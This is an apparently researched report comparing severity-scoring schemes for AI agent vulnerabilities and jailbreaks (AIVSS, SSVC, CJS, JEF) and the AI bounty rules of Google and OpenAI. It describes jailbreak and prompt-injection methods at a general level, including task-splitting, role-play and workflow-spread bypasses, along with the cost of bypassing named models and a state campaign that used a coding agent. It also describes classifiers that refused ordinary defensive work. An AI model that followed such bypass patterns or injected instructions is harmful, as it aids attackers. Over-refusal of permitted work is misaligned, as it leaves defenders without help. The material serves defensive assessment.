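OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores across findings and to treat scores in the same band as equal because, it says, the scores rank findings by severity but don't measure how much they differ. The CVSS scores that go into the AIVSS formula have the same limitation, yet the formula subtracts them from 10 and multiplies the result.

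### The agent's riskiness and the flaw's severity

In version 0.5, OWASP told assessors to calculate one factor sum for the agent and reuse it for every flaw, though its own examples used a different sum for each scenario. In version 0.8, OWASP calls the uplift specific to each vulnerability. But most factors still describe the agent, such as whether it has long-term memory, so they don't change from one flaw to the next.

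If a team does use one factor sum for all of an agent's flaws, the uplift can't change their order. With the same threat multiplier and no mitigation, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{AIVSS} = 10k + (1-k)\times\text{CVSS}, \qquad k = \frac{F\,T}{10}$$

For the payment agent, *k* is about 0.53. Every flaw in that agent scores 5.3 points plus less than half of its CVSS score, so two flaws that are 4 points apart in CVSS end up 1.9 points apart. The flaws stay in the same order, but the differences between them are harder to see.

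The AIVSS scores for OWASP's ten examples bunch together in this way, even though their factor sums vary. CVSS puts three examples in the Critical band, three in High, three in Medium and one in Low, while AIVSS puts seven in Critical and three in High. A team that follows OWASP's advice to treat scores in one band as equal would have seven findings tied as the most severe.

Some of the uplift also comes from counting the agent's access to other systems twice. OWASP tells assessors to rate the CVSS impact on other systems by everything the compromised agent can reach through its tools and other agents. In its tool misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development systems raises the CVSS impact ratings and is then part of the reason for full marks on Tools and Multi-agent.

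There is still a good case for recording how risky an agent is. A company that runs the same flawed component in 50 agents needs to know which one to fix first, and a published base score doesn't provide that information. The factor ratings could provide it as a separate label, without changing the flaw's score.

A separate label would also be easier to keep up to date. OWASP wants a new assessment whenever a change might affect a system's risks. Westcott counted 555 releases of OpenAI's coding agent Codex between January and mid-July 2026 and assumed that 3 per cent of them required a new assessment. On that assumption, a company would have had to rescore each flaw more than 15 times. Westcott's employer, Spektion, sells a competing approach based on monitoring software as it runs. Still, keeping the ratings current is difficult because neither the developer nor the company using the agent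 has all the information they require. The developer knows what changed in a release, but the company decides which tools and permissions the agent has.

### An action instead of a score

In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an assessor answers a few multiple-choice questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action rather than a numerical score. OWASP's version 0.8 document mentions an SSVC variant for AI agents, which is still in draft and is being developed in parallel with the scoring method, not as part of it. OWASP intends people to use the variant and the scoring method together.

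The draft tree is in CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, whose introduction is still a placeholder. It asks three questions.

- **Exploitation:** is there no known exploit, a public one, or active use by attackers?
- **Agentic Impact Level:** is the agent a *copilot*, which needs human oversight and can't run code, a *specialist* with significant autonomy in one area, or a *prime mover* with broad autonomy over other systems?
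- **Systemic Impact:** would a compromise be contained, affect a major business function (significant), or threaten the whole organisation or public safety (critical)?

| Exploitation and agent | Contained | Significant | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, copilot | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| None, specialist | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| None, prime mover | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
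| Public, copilot | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Public, specialist | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
| Public, prime mover | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Active, copilot | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Active, specialist | Out-of-cycle | Immediate | Immediate |
| Active, prime mover | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

In SSVC generally, *defer* means doing nothing for now, *scheduled* means fixing the flaw in routine maintenance, *out-of-cycle* means fixing it sooner, and *immediate* means dropping other work to fix it. The read-only assistant is a copilot with contained impact, and the payment agent is a specialist with significant impact. If the exploit for the mail injection is public, the assistant's fix is scheduled and the payment agent's is out-of-cycle. If attackers start using the exploit, the assistant's fix becomes out-of-cycle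 and the payment agent's becomes immediate.

A team can't tell from a score of 9.3 when to act until somebody sets a policy, such as fixing every Critical flaw within a week. An SSVC label has the policy built in, and anyone who disagrees with it can point to the row they would change. One answer can also determine the label, which no single factor can do in AIVSS. For example, active attacks on a prime mover always lead to immediate action, whatever the answer about impact.

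The drawback is that a label is specific to one organisation's situation. A vendor can publish a base score for all its customers, but it can't know whether a compromise would threaten a particular customer's business. A team with twenty out-of-cycle fixes also can't use the four labels to decide which to start with.

A more basic gap in the draft is that none of its questions clearly covers what the particular flaw lets an attacker do. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* tells organisations to rate the agent as a whole rather than each vulnerability, which keeps the agent's riskiness separate and avoids constant rescoring. But Systemic Impact is also defined by what the agent can affect. On a literal reading, an injection that spoils one summary gets the same label as one that empties the company's account, if both are in the same agent and both exploits are public. In a prime mover with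 critical impact, every flaw is labelled immediate, even without a known exploit. An assessor can avoid this by rating Systemic Impact for the specific attack, and the finished version ought to include that instruction.

The agent levels also produce odd results. CERT/CC recommends deriving them from three other ratings: the agent's power to act, how much it adapts to its surroundings, and how predictable it is. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Execution Power* bases the power rating partly on whether the agent needs human approval. CERT/CC defines a prime mover as having broad autonomy, but an agent with the lowest power to act still counts as one if it is highly adaptive and opaque.

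### Findings with a base score of zero

OWASP asks AIVSS assessors for a CVSS v4.0 score, which they can work out without a published CVE. All ten of OWASP's examples are invented scenarios. Westcott's objection that AIVSS works only for flaws with a published CVE therefore overstates the requirement.

A pure guardrail bypass is a harder case. Its CVSS score is 0.0, which OWASP's reporting format accepts, so the uplift becomes the whole score. With a known exploit, the uplift is 0.97 times the factor sum, which depends on the agent and not on what the user obtained. In an assistant with a factor sum of 3.0, a bypass that gives expert help with cyberattacks and one that produces a rude poem both score 2.9. In an agent with a factor sum of 8.0, both score 7.8 (High).

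OWASP gives no special rule for such findings. In one of its attack scenarios, an attacker jailbreaks a data analysis agent by persuading it to play an unrestricted diagnostic tool. But the attacker then gets the agent to query a database and return password hashes, so CVSS can score the loss of confidentiality.

The SSVC draft doesn't need a base score, but it has trouble with bypasses too. A chatbot with no tools can't affect any other system, so its impact is rated "contained". With a public exploit, the poem and the cyberattack help are then both rated "scheduled". An assessor could call the cyberattack help "critical", because the definition of critical mentions public safety, and that would raise its rating to "out-of-cycle". The tree has no question about how much the help adds to what an attacker could already do.

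## When is a guardrail bypass severe in its own right?

In June 2026, a dispute about how much one bypass helped attackers took two of Anthropic's models offline for at least two weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations for defending software. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests or answers that look like help with a cyberattack.

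Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's guardrails, prompting it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). After the US government learned of the report, it imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. Steptoe's *The AI in your practice can vanish by government order* explains that giving a foreign national access inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The order also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

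### What the Fable 5 bypass unlocked

Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but disputed its severity. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

Fable 5 refused such ordinary work because Anthropic had set its classifiers to block more than the dangerous requests. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited (writing ransomware, for example), high-risk dual use (developing exploits), low-risk dual use (finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find) and benign (debugging). The classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two categories, but they also block much of the third as a "safety margin" that makes harmful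 requests less likely to get through. Anthropic calls a bypass *minor* if it reaches only into this margin, *narrow* if it unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and *universal* if it unlocks a whole class of them. It rated the Amazon bypass minor.

That label is questionable because writing code that demonstrates an exploit looks a lot like exploit development, which Anthropic's own list classes as high-risk. Anthropic's better argument is that the code gave an attacker nothing new.

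Willison quoted a more radical objection, that the prompts were defensive requests and getting an answer to them "is not a guardrail bypass". The bypass was real, because the guardrail was set to refuse those requests. But the requests were indeed defensive work. Defenders ask models to find a bug, fix it and test the fix every day, and removing that ability would make a model worse at repairing software. We can therefore infer very little about severity from the fact that a guardrail was bypassed.

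The result of Anthropic's comparison depends on whether the weaker models got the same code, hints and number of attempts, because finding a flaw in a short file that somebody has already singled out is far easier than finding it in a whole codebase. The comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The same technique might have let the model find harder ones, though Anthropic says it exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos 5.

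Overreacting to a bypass also does harm. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. Defenders lost access to both models for two weeks, until the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. As an example of what defenders stood to lose, Scientific American cites Mozilla, whose Firefox team found 271 vulnerabilities with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed them.

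The number of bypasses found in a model doesn't show how severe they are. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI, announced in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it had already collected eleven jailbreaks for Fable 5. Eleven bypasses that reach only into the safety margin would matter less than one that produces a working ransomware kit.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

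On 2 July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating guardrail bypasses, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor rates a bypass on four axes.

| Axis | High rating | Low rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Nothing beyond what existing tools provide |
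| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try, and the model does most of the work | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public, or very easy to find | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential |

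*Capability gain* depends on whether the output helps people who already know how to attack computers, while *ease of weaponization* depends on how skilled the user must be with language models. A bypass might need an expert prompter and yield only beginner-level material, or the reverse. Unreliable output also lowers capability gain. If the model proposes twenty exploits and only one works, finding it takes the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

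The assessor adds the four ratings, and the total falls into one of five bands: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. Two rules modify the sum. With *G*, *B*, *W* and *D* for the axes in the order of the table,

$$\text{initial level} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } G = 0 \\ \text{band}(G+B+W+D) & \text{if } G > 0 \end{cases} \qquad \text{final level} \ge \text{initial level}$$

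The first rule ends scoring as soon as the capability gain is zero. The second lets assessors raise the level at their discretion but never lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a bypass that becomes materially worse when combined with other open findings.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A prompt publicly available online that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. Getting a model to produce the kind of SQL injection example found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

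CJS can therefore distinguish between two findings that both score 0.0 under CVSS. The rude poem about sofas gives an attacker no new capability, so the assessor rates it CJS-0 and stops there. The bypass that gives expert help breaking into company networks gets a high rating for capability gain, and its CJS level then depends on how widely and how easily it works. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would also be CJS-0, or close to it.

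The stopping rule saves time, but assessors can easily apply it too early. A careful researcher who finds a bypass may test it on something harmless, such as that tutorial SQL injection. The demonstration then shows no capability gain, even if the technique would work just as well for novel exploits. An assessor who rates only what the report contains will close a universal bypass as informational. The gain has to be measured on what the technique can unlock, so somebody has to try it on harder tasks before scoring the gain as zero. The developer is usually the only party able to do this safely, which gives it a lot of influence over the rating. Adam Gleave, who leads the testing organisation FAR.AI, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers contest the severity of what outsiders report.

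The opposite mistake is to rate each answer separately when the gain comes from all of them together. Penligent's *Claude Jailbreak Risk Has Moved Beyond Chat*, an article from a security vendor, summarises a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers split their operations into small, innocent-looking tasks for the coding agent Claude Code and said the work was defensive testing. Anthropic assessed that they had targeted roughly 30 organisations. An experienced hacker could probably have done many of those tasks without help, and an assessor who compared each one with existing tools might find no gain in any of them. The attackers gained speed and scale, which CJS can count as a large saving of expert time if the assessor looks at the whole operation.

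### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021, to show that the severity level depends on the date. The flaw was in Log4j, logging software built into a huge number of Java programs, and it let an outsider run commands on a server by getting the server to log a particular piece of text.

Suppose someone had bypassed a model's safeguards that month and the model had found Log4Shell before anyone else. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it then. The capability gain is therefore high, and an attacker would pay for a capability they couldn't get elsewhere.

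If the technique could find only this one flaw, its breadth rating is zero, which lowers the total even though the flaw endangered servers worldwide. Raters can use their discretion to assign a higher level. Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software as an example of an output that justifies doing so, even when the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

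Now suppose someone uses a bypass to get a present-day model to find the same flaw. The model does the same thing as in the earlier case, but every scanner now detects the flaw and its details are public, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0. Log4Shell's CVSS base score, by contrast, was 10.0 in 2021 and is still 10.0, because CVSS rates the flaw itself and an unpatched server is as exposed as ever. CJS rates what the bypass adds to an attacker's options, which is nothing once everyone has the information.

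### A shared scale for the industry

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes it as similar in style to CVSS, with grades for capability gain, scope and how easily an attacker can deploy the bypass. These criteria closely resemble the first three axes of CJS, so the main difference may be who backs the scale. Developers who would hesitate to adopt a competitor's draft may be more willing to accept one from a body they belong to.

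Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have a use for such ratings. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that every member has published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks set capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs additional safeguards because it could enable serious harm without them. A universal bypass of those safeguards, unlike one that reaches only into the safety margin, restores the situation that the developer had judged too dangerous to allow.

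### Does the bypassed model still give good answers?

A model that has stopped refusing may still give bad answers. Some bypasses hide the request in a story, translate it into an obscure language or surround it with pages of distracting text. The model then has to solve the actual problem despite these complications, and its answer can be useless even if it looks alarming.

Researchers can't easily measure the quality of a jailbroken model's answers about weapons or malware, because checking them takes rare expertise and is itself dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead trained and instructed models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then applied eight published jailbreaks and compared the accuracy of the answers with the original model's. The jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell, in the worst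 case by 92 per cent. The loss varied widely between techniques, so a bypass's success rate was a poor guide to the quality of the answers. The models tested are now old, and the size of the loss may be different for current ones.

A developer that has a second version of a model with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic has in Mythos 5, could run a similar comparison on real security tasks. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, the less guarded version solves 60, the bypassed version solves 15, and the best freely available tool solves 20. The bypass works, but the model has lost most of its capability, and an attacker would usually do better with the free tool. If another bypass lets the model solve 50, the attacker gains a lot. The assessor should also check which tasks the model solved, because even the weaker bypass would matter if five of the 15 were tasks that no other tool could solve.

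### 0DIN's formula

0DIN includes answer quality in its own score. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* rates a technique from 0 to 10:

$$\text{JEF} = 10 \times (0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.3\,RT + 0.3\,FD)$$

*BV* is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique affects, and *BM* is the share of tested models. *RT*, for retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which it works, or zero if nobody can adapt it to a different subject. *FD*, for fidelity, is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's worked example, a technique affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average fidelity of 80 per cent:

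$$10 \times (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95$$

Vendors count for more than models because a technique that works on several companies' products has beaten safeguards that were built separately.

0DIN measures fidelity with five standard tests. In four, the model is asked for instructions for making illegal drugs or chemical and biological weapons, and in the fifth, for the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book. The drug and weapons tests check whether an answer contains the necessary ingredients and process conditions, and the fentanyl test gives little credit for generic laboratory lists. The Harry Potter test measures how much of the text matches the original. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a later set of seven scoring modules that also covers genetic manipulation.

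These checks are repeatable, and they catch vague answers that only sound dangerous. They can't establish that a procedure works, because an answer can contain all the right ingredients in the wrong order.

The formula can also give odd results. Every technique in the table below, except 0DIN's own example, was tested on 15 models from six vendors.

| Technique | BV | BM | RT | FD | JEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
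| 0DIN's example | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.667 | 0.8 | 6.95 |
| One model, one subject, perfect answers | 0.167 | 0.067 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Every vendor, model and subject, worthless answers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 7.0 |

The last row is an extreme case that 0DIN's submission rules should exclude, because an answer must score at least 70 per cent on a test (80 per cent for Harry Potter) to be eligible. But if every answer scores at least 70 per cent, fidelity can change the severity score by at most 0.9 points. Differences in severity then depend almost entirely on how widely the bypass works across models and subjects.

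The middle row is more worrying because it could describe a technique that makes the world's most capable model write working attacks on power stations, and 3.5 would seem too low for that. JEF has no term for capability gain. It also counts subjects equally, so reproducing a children's book adds as much to retargetability as explaining a nerve agent. JEF is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a technique makes possible, but it is reasonable for ranking techniques by how many safeguards they defeat, which is useful to a programme that reports findings to many vendors.

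### What a universal bypass costs to find

FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal attack, which it defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks or biology (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. The estimate assumes that the attacker uses the same software.

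| Model, July 2026 | Estimated cost of a universal bypass |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains; $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |

This roughly measures discoverability, and its definition of success includes breadth. It improves on a 0-to-4 rating because "$24" and "over $14,000" can be compared directly and others can try to reproduce them. FAR.AI warns that the figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal bypasses about tenfold. The team also held back some attacks, so failing to find a bypass doesn't guarantee that none exists.

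The cost is that of finding a bypass for the first time. Once somebody posts it online, the next attacker pays nothing, and a $14,000 bypass becomes as discoverable as a $24 one. The cost is therefore a better measure of a model's safeguards than of a particular report's severity. It also doesn't depend on what the model can do once bypassed, so a cheap bypass of a weak model may be less serious than an expensive bypass of a strong one.

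Other testers measure effort in time. Davies (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers had broken every frontier model they examined. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies reserves the term "universal" for techniques that keep working through a long harmful process with many exchanges, as opposed to getting a model to say something toxic once. That is a more demanding test than succeeding on three quarters of separate requests. If a project needs ten answers and each request has an independent 75 per cent chance of success, all ten succeed on the first attempt only 6 per cent of the time, although an attacker can rework the requests that fail.

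Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives success rates for attacks on newer models as of November 2026. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7 per cent chance of breaking the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4 per cent chance of breaking those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 52 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success against Gemini 4 Neon, and 213 against GPT-6.2 Astra.

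### The baseline problem

Capability gain is the right way to separate a serious bypass from a cosmetic one, but it makes a rating depend on other companies' products. Anthropic counts weaker AI models among the existing tools available to an attacker. As those models improve, the gain from any bypass shrinks, so a bypass rated CJS-3 last year may rate only CJS-0 today. A rating is therefore hard to interpret without a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

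The gain from a bypass can also rise without any change to the technique. A bypass rated informational on one model unlocks more if it also works on a much more capable successor. 0DIN tests new models against every bypass that has worked before. Teams should rate informational findings again when a new model comes out.

Comparing a bypass with help available elsewhere can also be circular. Suppose that two companies have equally capable models and someone can bypass both. Each company can argue that its bypass adds nothing, because an attacker could get the same help from the other company's model. Both findings are then rated CJS-0, although together the two bypasses have made a dangerous capability available to attackers. FAR.AI's results make this a practical concern. A $24 bypass of one leading model could lower the severity of bypasses in all its rivals, at least for help that the weaker-guarded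 model can give.

An assessor could compare what a bypass provides with what other models provide when their safeguards are working. Each company would then be responsible for its own bypass, even if other models can be bypassed too. However, this comparison would overstate how much the bypass helps real attackers, because they use whichever model is easiest to break. The assessor could therefore record both the gain over tools that anyone can use as intended and the gain over everything an attacker can get, including bypassed models. The first is better for deciding whether the developer has something to fix, and the second for deciding whether to treat the finding as an emergency.

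Penligent makes the related point about Fable 5 that a safeguard designed to block some behaviour has failed if someone gets around it, whatever other models can do. That is a good reason to record the failure and look for its cause, since the next person to use the same gap may want something worse, but it isn't a good reason to call the failure severe.

### What the sum can hide

Because CJS adds its ratings, a low rating on one axis can cancel out a high one on another. Take two invented findings:

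| Finding | Gain | Breadth | Weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level attack on one widely used product, known to one researcher | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Slight help for beginners with a few common attacks, already public | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

They get the same initial level, wherever the band boundaries lie. Most security teams would want to hear about the first one immediately. Anthropic's discretion rule allows for this, but an assessor has to notice that the sum has given the wrong level. Publishing the four ratings next to the level, as CVSS does with its vector, would show the difference.

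If every point on an axis stands for the same multiple of danger, adding points is equivalent to multiplying the dangers, which suits a scale whose levels are meant to grow exponentially. Anthropic's *Attack navigator* notes that traditional equations for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. A sum doesn't become zero just because one of its terms is zero, so CJS needs a separate rule for zero gain.

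However, this rule can make a rating jump when the capability gain goes from 0 to 1. A public prompt that works on many tasks at the first attempt is CJS-0 if its capability gain is 0, but with a gain of 1 it gets that point plus full marks on the other three axes. This step is also the hardest to judge, because the assessor has to decide whether a slight convenience counts as going beyond existing tools. If a developer and a reporter disagree about a bypass, they will probably be disagreeing about this step.

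The rule against lowering a level also pushes the dispute toward the axis scores. It stops a company from using its discretion to play down an embarrassing finding after scoring. But an assessor who thinks the sum overrates a harmless bypass can correct it only by going back and changing an axis score, and the simplest change is to score capability gain as zero.

### Where the bypassed model is running

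None of the four axes directly covers the product the model runs in. Penligent proposes adding the affected agent's authority, including the data it can read and the tools it can use. That authority would matter for a mail assistant with access to customer records, but including it in a bypass score would mix two kinds of finding. If a stranger's email gets the assistant to hand over those records, that is a structural injection flaw, which CVSS can already score. Adding the records to the bypass score would count the same harm twice.

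A guardrail bypass is plainly worse when the model can act through the user's own tools, even though no trust boundary inside the system has been crossed. With only the user's account, a bypassed agent that has a command line and internet access can carry out an attack that a bypassed chatbot could only explain. CJS partly accounts for this under ease of weaponization, where a bypass rates higher if the model does more of the work of the attack. An assessor should therefore rate the bypass in the most capable product where it works, and name that product.

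Testing only in a chat window can miss a bypass entirely. Penligent describes a July 2026 study of coding agents in GitHub Copilot, using four models. Under several direct or simplified conditions, only eight of 816 attempts produced the unsafe material. When the researchers spread the work over a full programming workflow, all 816 did. A developer that had tested its safeguards only with direct requests would have had good reason to think they worked.

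Who is using the bypass also matters, and Anthropic assesses that separately with its ARiES score. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rates accounts and attack techniques by the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. A bypass that would be a minor concern in a student's account can be an emergency when used by a group already breaking into hospitals. CJS rates the technique before anyone knows who will use it, so a developer that finds such a group using it has grounds to act faster than the CJS level alone would suggest.

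## Which findings do vendors and bounty programmes accept?

Someone who reports a severe guardrail bypass may still receive no payment. Companies that run bug bounties publish rules on what counts as a *qualifying finding*, meaning a report they will rate, fix and possibly pay for. The large AI companies mostly pay for flaws that let an attacker harm another user or the company itself. They reject most jailbreaks, but a few programmes accept bypasses that get a model to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

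### What Google pays for

Google began paying for reports of flaws in generative AI in October 2023, as part of an existing bounty programme for abuse of its products. It received more than 140 reports in the first year. Brown and Jaycox write that about one in six led a product team to make a change, about the same share as in Google's other programmes. But people submitting reports struggled with the rules, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two Google managers as admitting that the scope "wasn't always clear".

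In October 2025, Google announced a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). The programme covers flaws in which interaction with a model is integral to the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. An ordinary SQL injection like LiteLLM's wouldn't meet that definition, even in an AI product. Google also added categories for AI features to the bounty for its Chrome browser (Google, 2026).

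The programme has eight categories. The table gives the highest base reward in each category for a *flagship* product, such as Search, Gmail or the Gemini app.

| Category | What the attacker achieves | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Gets sensitive information out without the user's approval | $15,000 |
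| Phishing enablement | Plants a convincing, lasting fake on a Google-branded page that other users see | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Makes a lasting change to a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Gets data past an access check, with less serious results | Under $5,000 |
| Unauthorised usage | Turns on server features without permission | Under $5,000 |
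| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently blocks the service for somebody else | Under $5,000 |

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports the top two rewards and describes the attacks in scope. McDade (2025) gives the figures for phishing and model theft in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* adds context manipulation and mentions lower amounts for the last three categories.

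Google's reward also depends on the product. It pays up to $15,000 for a report of rogue actions in a *standard* product such as AI Studio, and up to $10,000 for a report of data theft in the lowest tier. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a single payment to $30,000. A reward is a poor substitute for a severity rating, since a victim may lose just as much through a product that Google considers minor.

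Press reports disagree about whether Google pays for prompt injection. SecurityWeek lists it as out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, while SQ Magazine lists it among the programme's targets. The examples that Particle.news attributes to Google resolve most of the conflict. They include an indirect injection that unlocks a smart lock through Google Home and another that summarises a victim's emails and sends them to the attacker. Google pays for an injection only when it has an effect such as opening a lock or stealing email. This is close to Thacker's view that the injection is usually only the means of delivering an attack.

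Under these rules, an email from a stranger that makes an AI assistant put a rude poem in its summary of someone's mail would probably earn no bounty, although it crosses a trust boundary. A hidden prompt that plants a lasting false memory in the same assistant could qualify as context manipulation.

Google's original rules contained an early version of the capability-gain test. Google (2023) excluded reports of using an AI product to do something potentially harmful that other tools already made possible. It gave two examples: finding a flaw in open-source software that public analysis tools could also find, and answering a harmful question when the answer was already online. The first example closely resembles Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 almost three years later, but Anthropic used the comparison to rate a bypass, while Google used it to decide whether to consider a report at all.

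### Google's reasons for refusing jailbreaks

Brown and Jaycox give three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of Google's bounty programme. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact on users is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but staff can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so Google might never finish fixing them.

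The first reason works well for the rude poem about sofas, but it doesn't work for a bypass that helps someone break into company networks, because the victims are outside the session and can't report anything.

Other companies have found ways to limit the problem of duplicate reports. OpenAI's first biology bounty for GPT-5.5 offered its full prize only to the first person whose jailbreak passed a fixed test, so staff didn't have to compare the winning entry with later ones. Anthropic pays for each novel universal jailbreak, so it still has to decide what counts as new, but it has far fewer reports to compare than it would if it accepted every report of a rude reply.

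The endless supply of jailbreaks is a good reason not to pay for every one, but a weaker reason to refuse them all, because a company can pay only for techniques that work on a wide range of dangerous requests. Gleave also disputes Google's later explanation that fixing content problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's classifier for the technique that Amazon reported lends this some support, although it also interrupted ordinary work more often.

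At the end of 2024, Google's Brown and Jaycox planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to develop ways of classifying their impact and recognising duplicates. Google's dedicated programme still excluded jailbreaks when it opened ten months later.

### OpenAI's three bounties

OpenAI runs separate bounties for security, safety and biology. The security bounty pays up to $100,000, according to DIGIT. In a 2024 version of its rules on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, OpenAI excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they had a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope. For example, it refused reports of getting the model to write malicious code or pretend to reveal secrets. It also excluded running Python inside the model's sandbox, which is an intended feature. Anyone reporting a suspected sandbox escape had to include the output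 of a system command as proof.

OpenAI's explanation was that safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That describes a model's general willingness to give harmful answers fairly well, but not an agent that forwards the user's mail to a stranger, because a developer can stop that by restricting the mail tool.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty for findings that pose a real risk but don't meet its definition of a security vulnerability. Researchers can report text from an outsider that hijacks a victim's agent, an agent that performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, or other agent behaviour with "plausible and material harm". The bounty also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including details of its models' reasoning, and ways to evade account bans or automation controls. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches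 Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists a maximum reward of $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem reported with clear steps for fixing it.

OpenAI divides similar flaws between its two bounties. A flaw that lets an outsider's email make an agent leak a user's files belongs in the safety bounty, while one that gives a user access to data beyond their own permissions, as in the order leak, belongs in the security bounty. Both are structural injection flaws, and the first may be worse. Staff can move reports between the programmes, which matters to reporters because one programme's maximum reward is more than thirteen times the other's.

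OpenAI accepts reports of third-party prompt injection only if the attack works at least 50 per cent of the time. This makes reports much easier to check, because a triager who makes five independent attempts at an attack with a 50 per cent success rate has a 97 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. Google has no such threshold to help its staff when they can't reproduce an attack. Brown and Jaycox describe staff who can't tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works once in a hundred tries.

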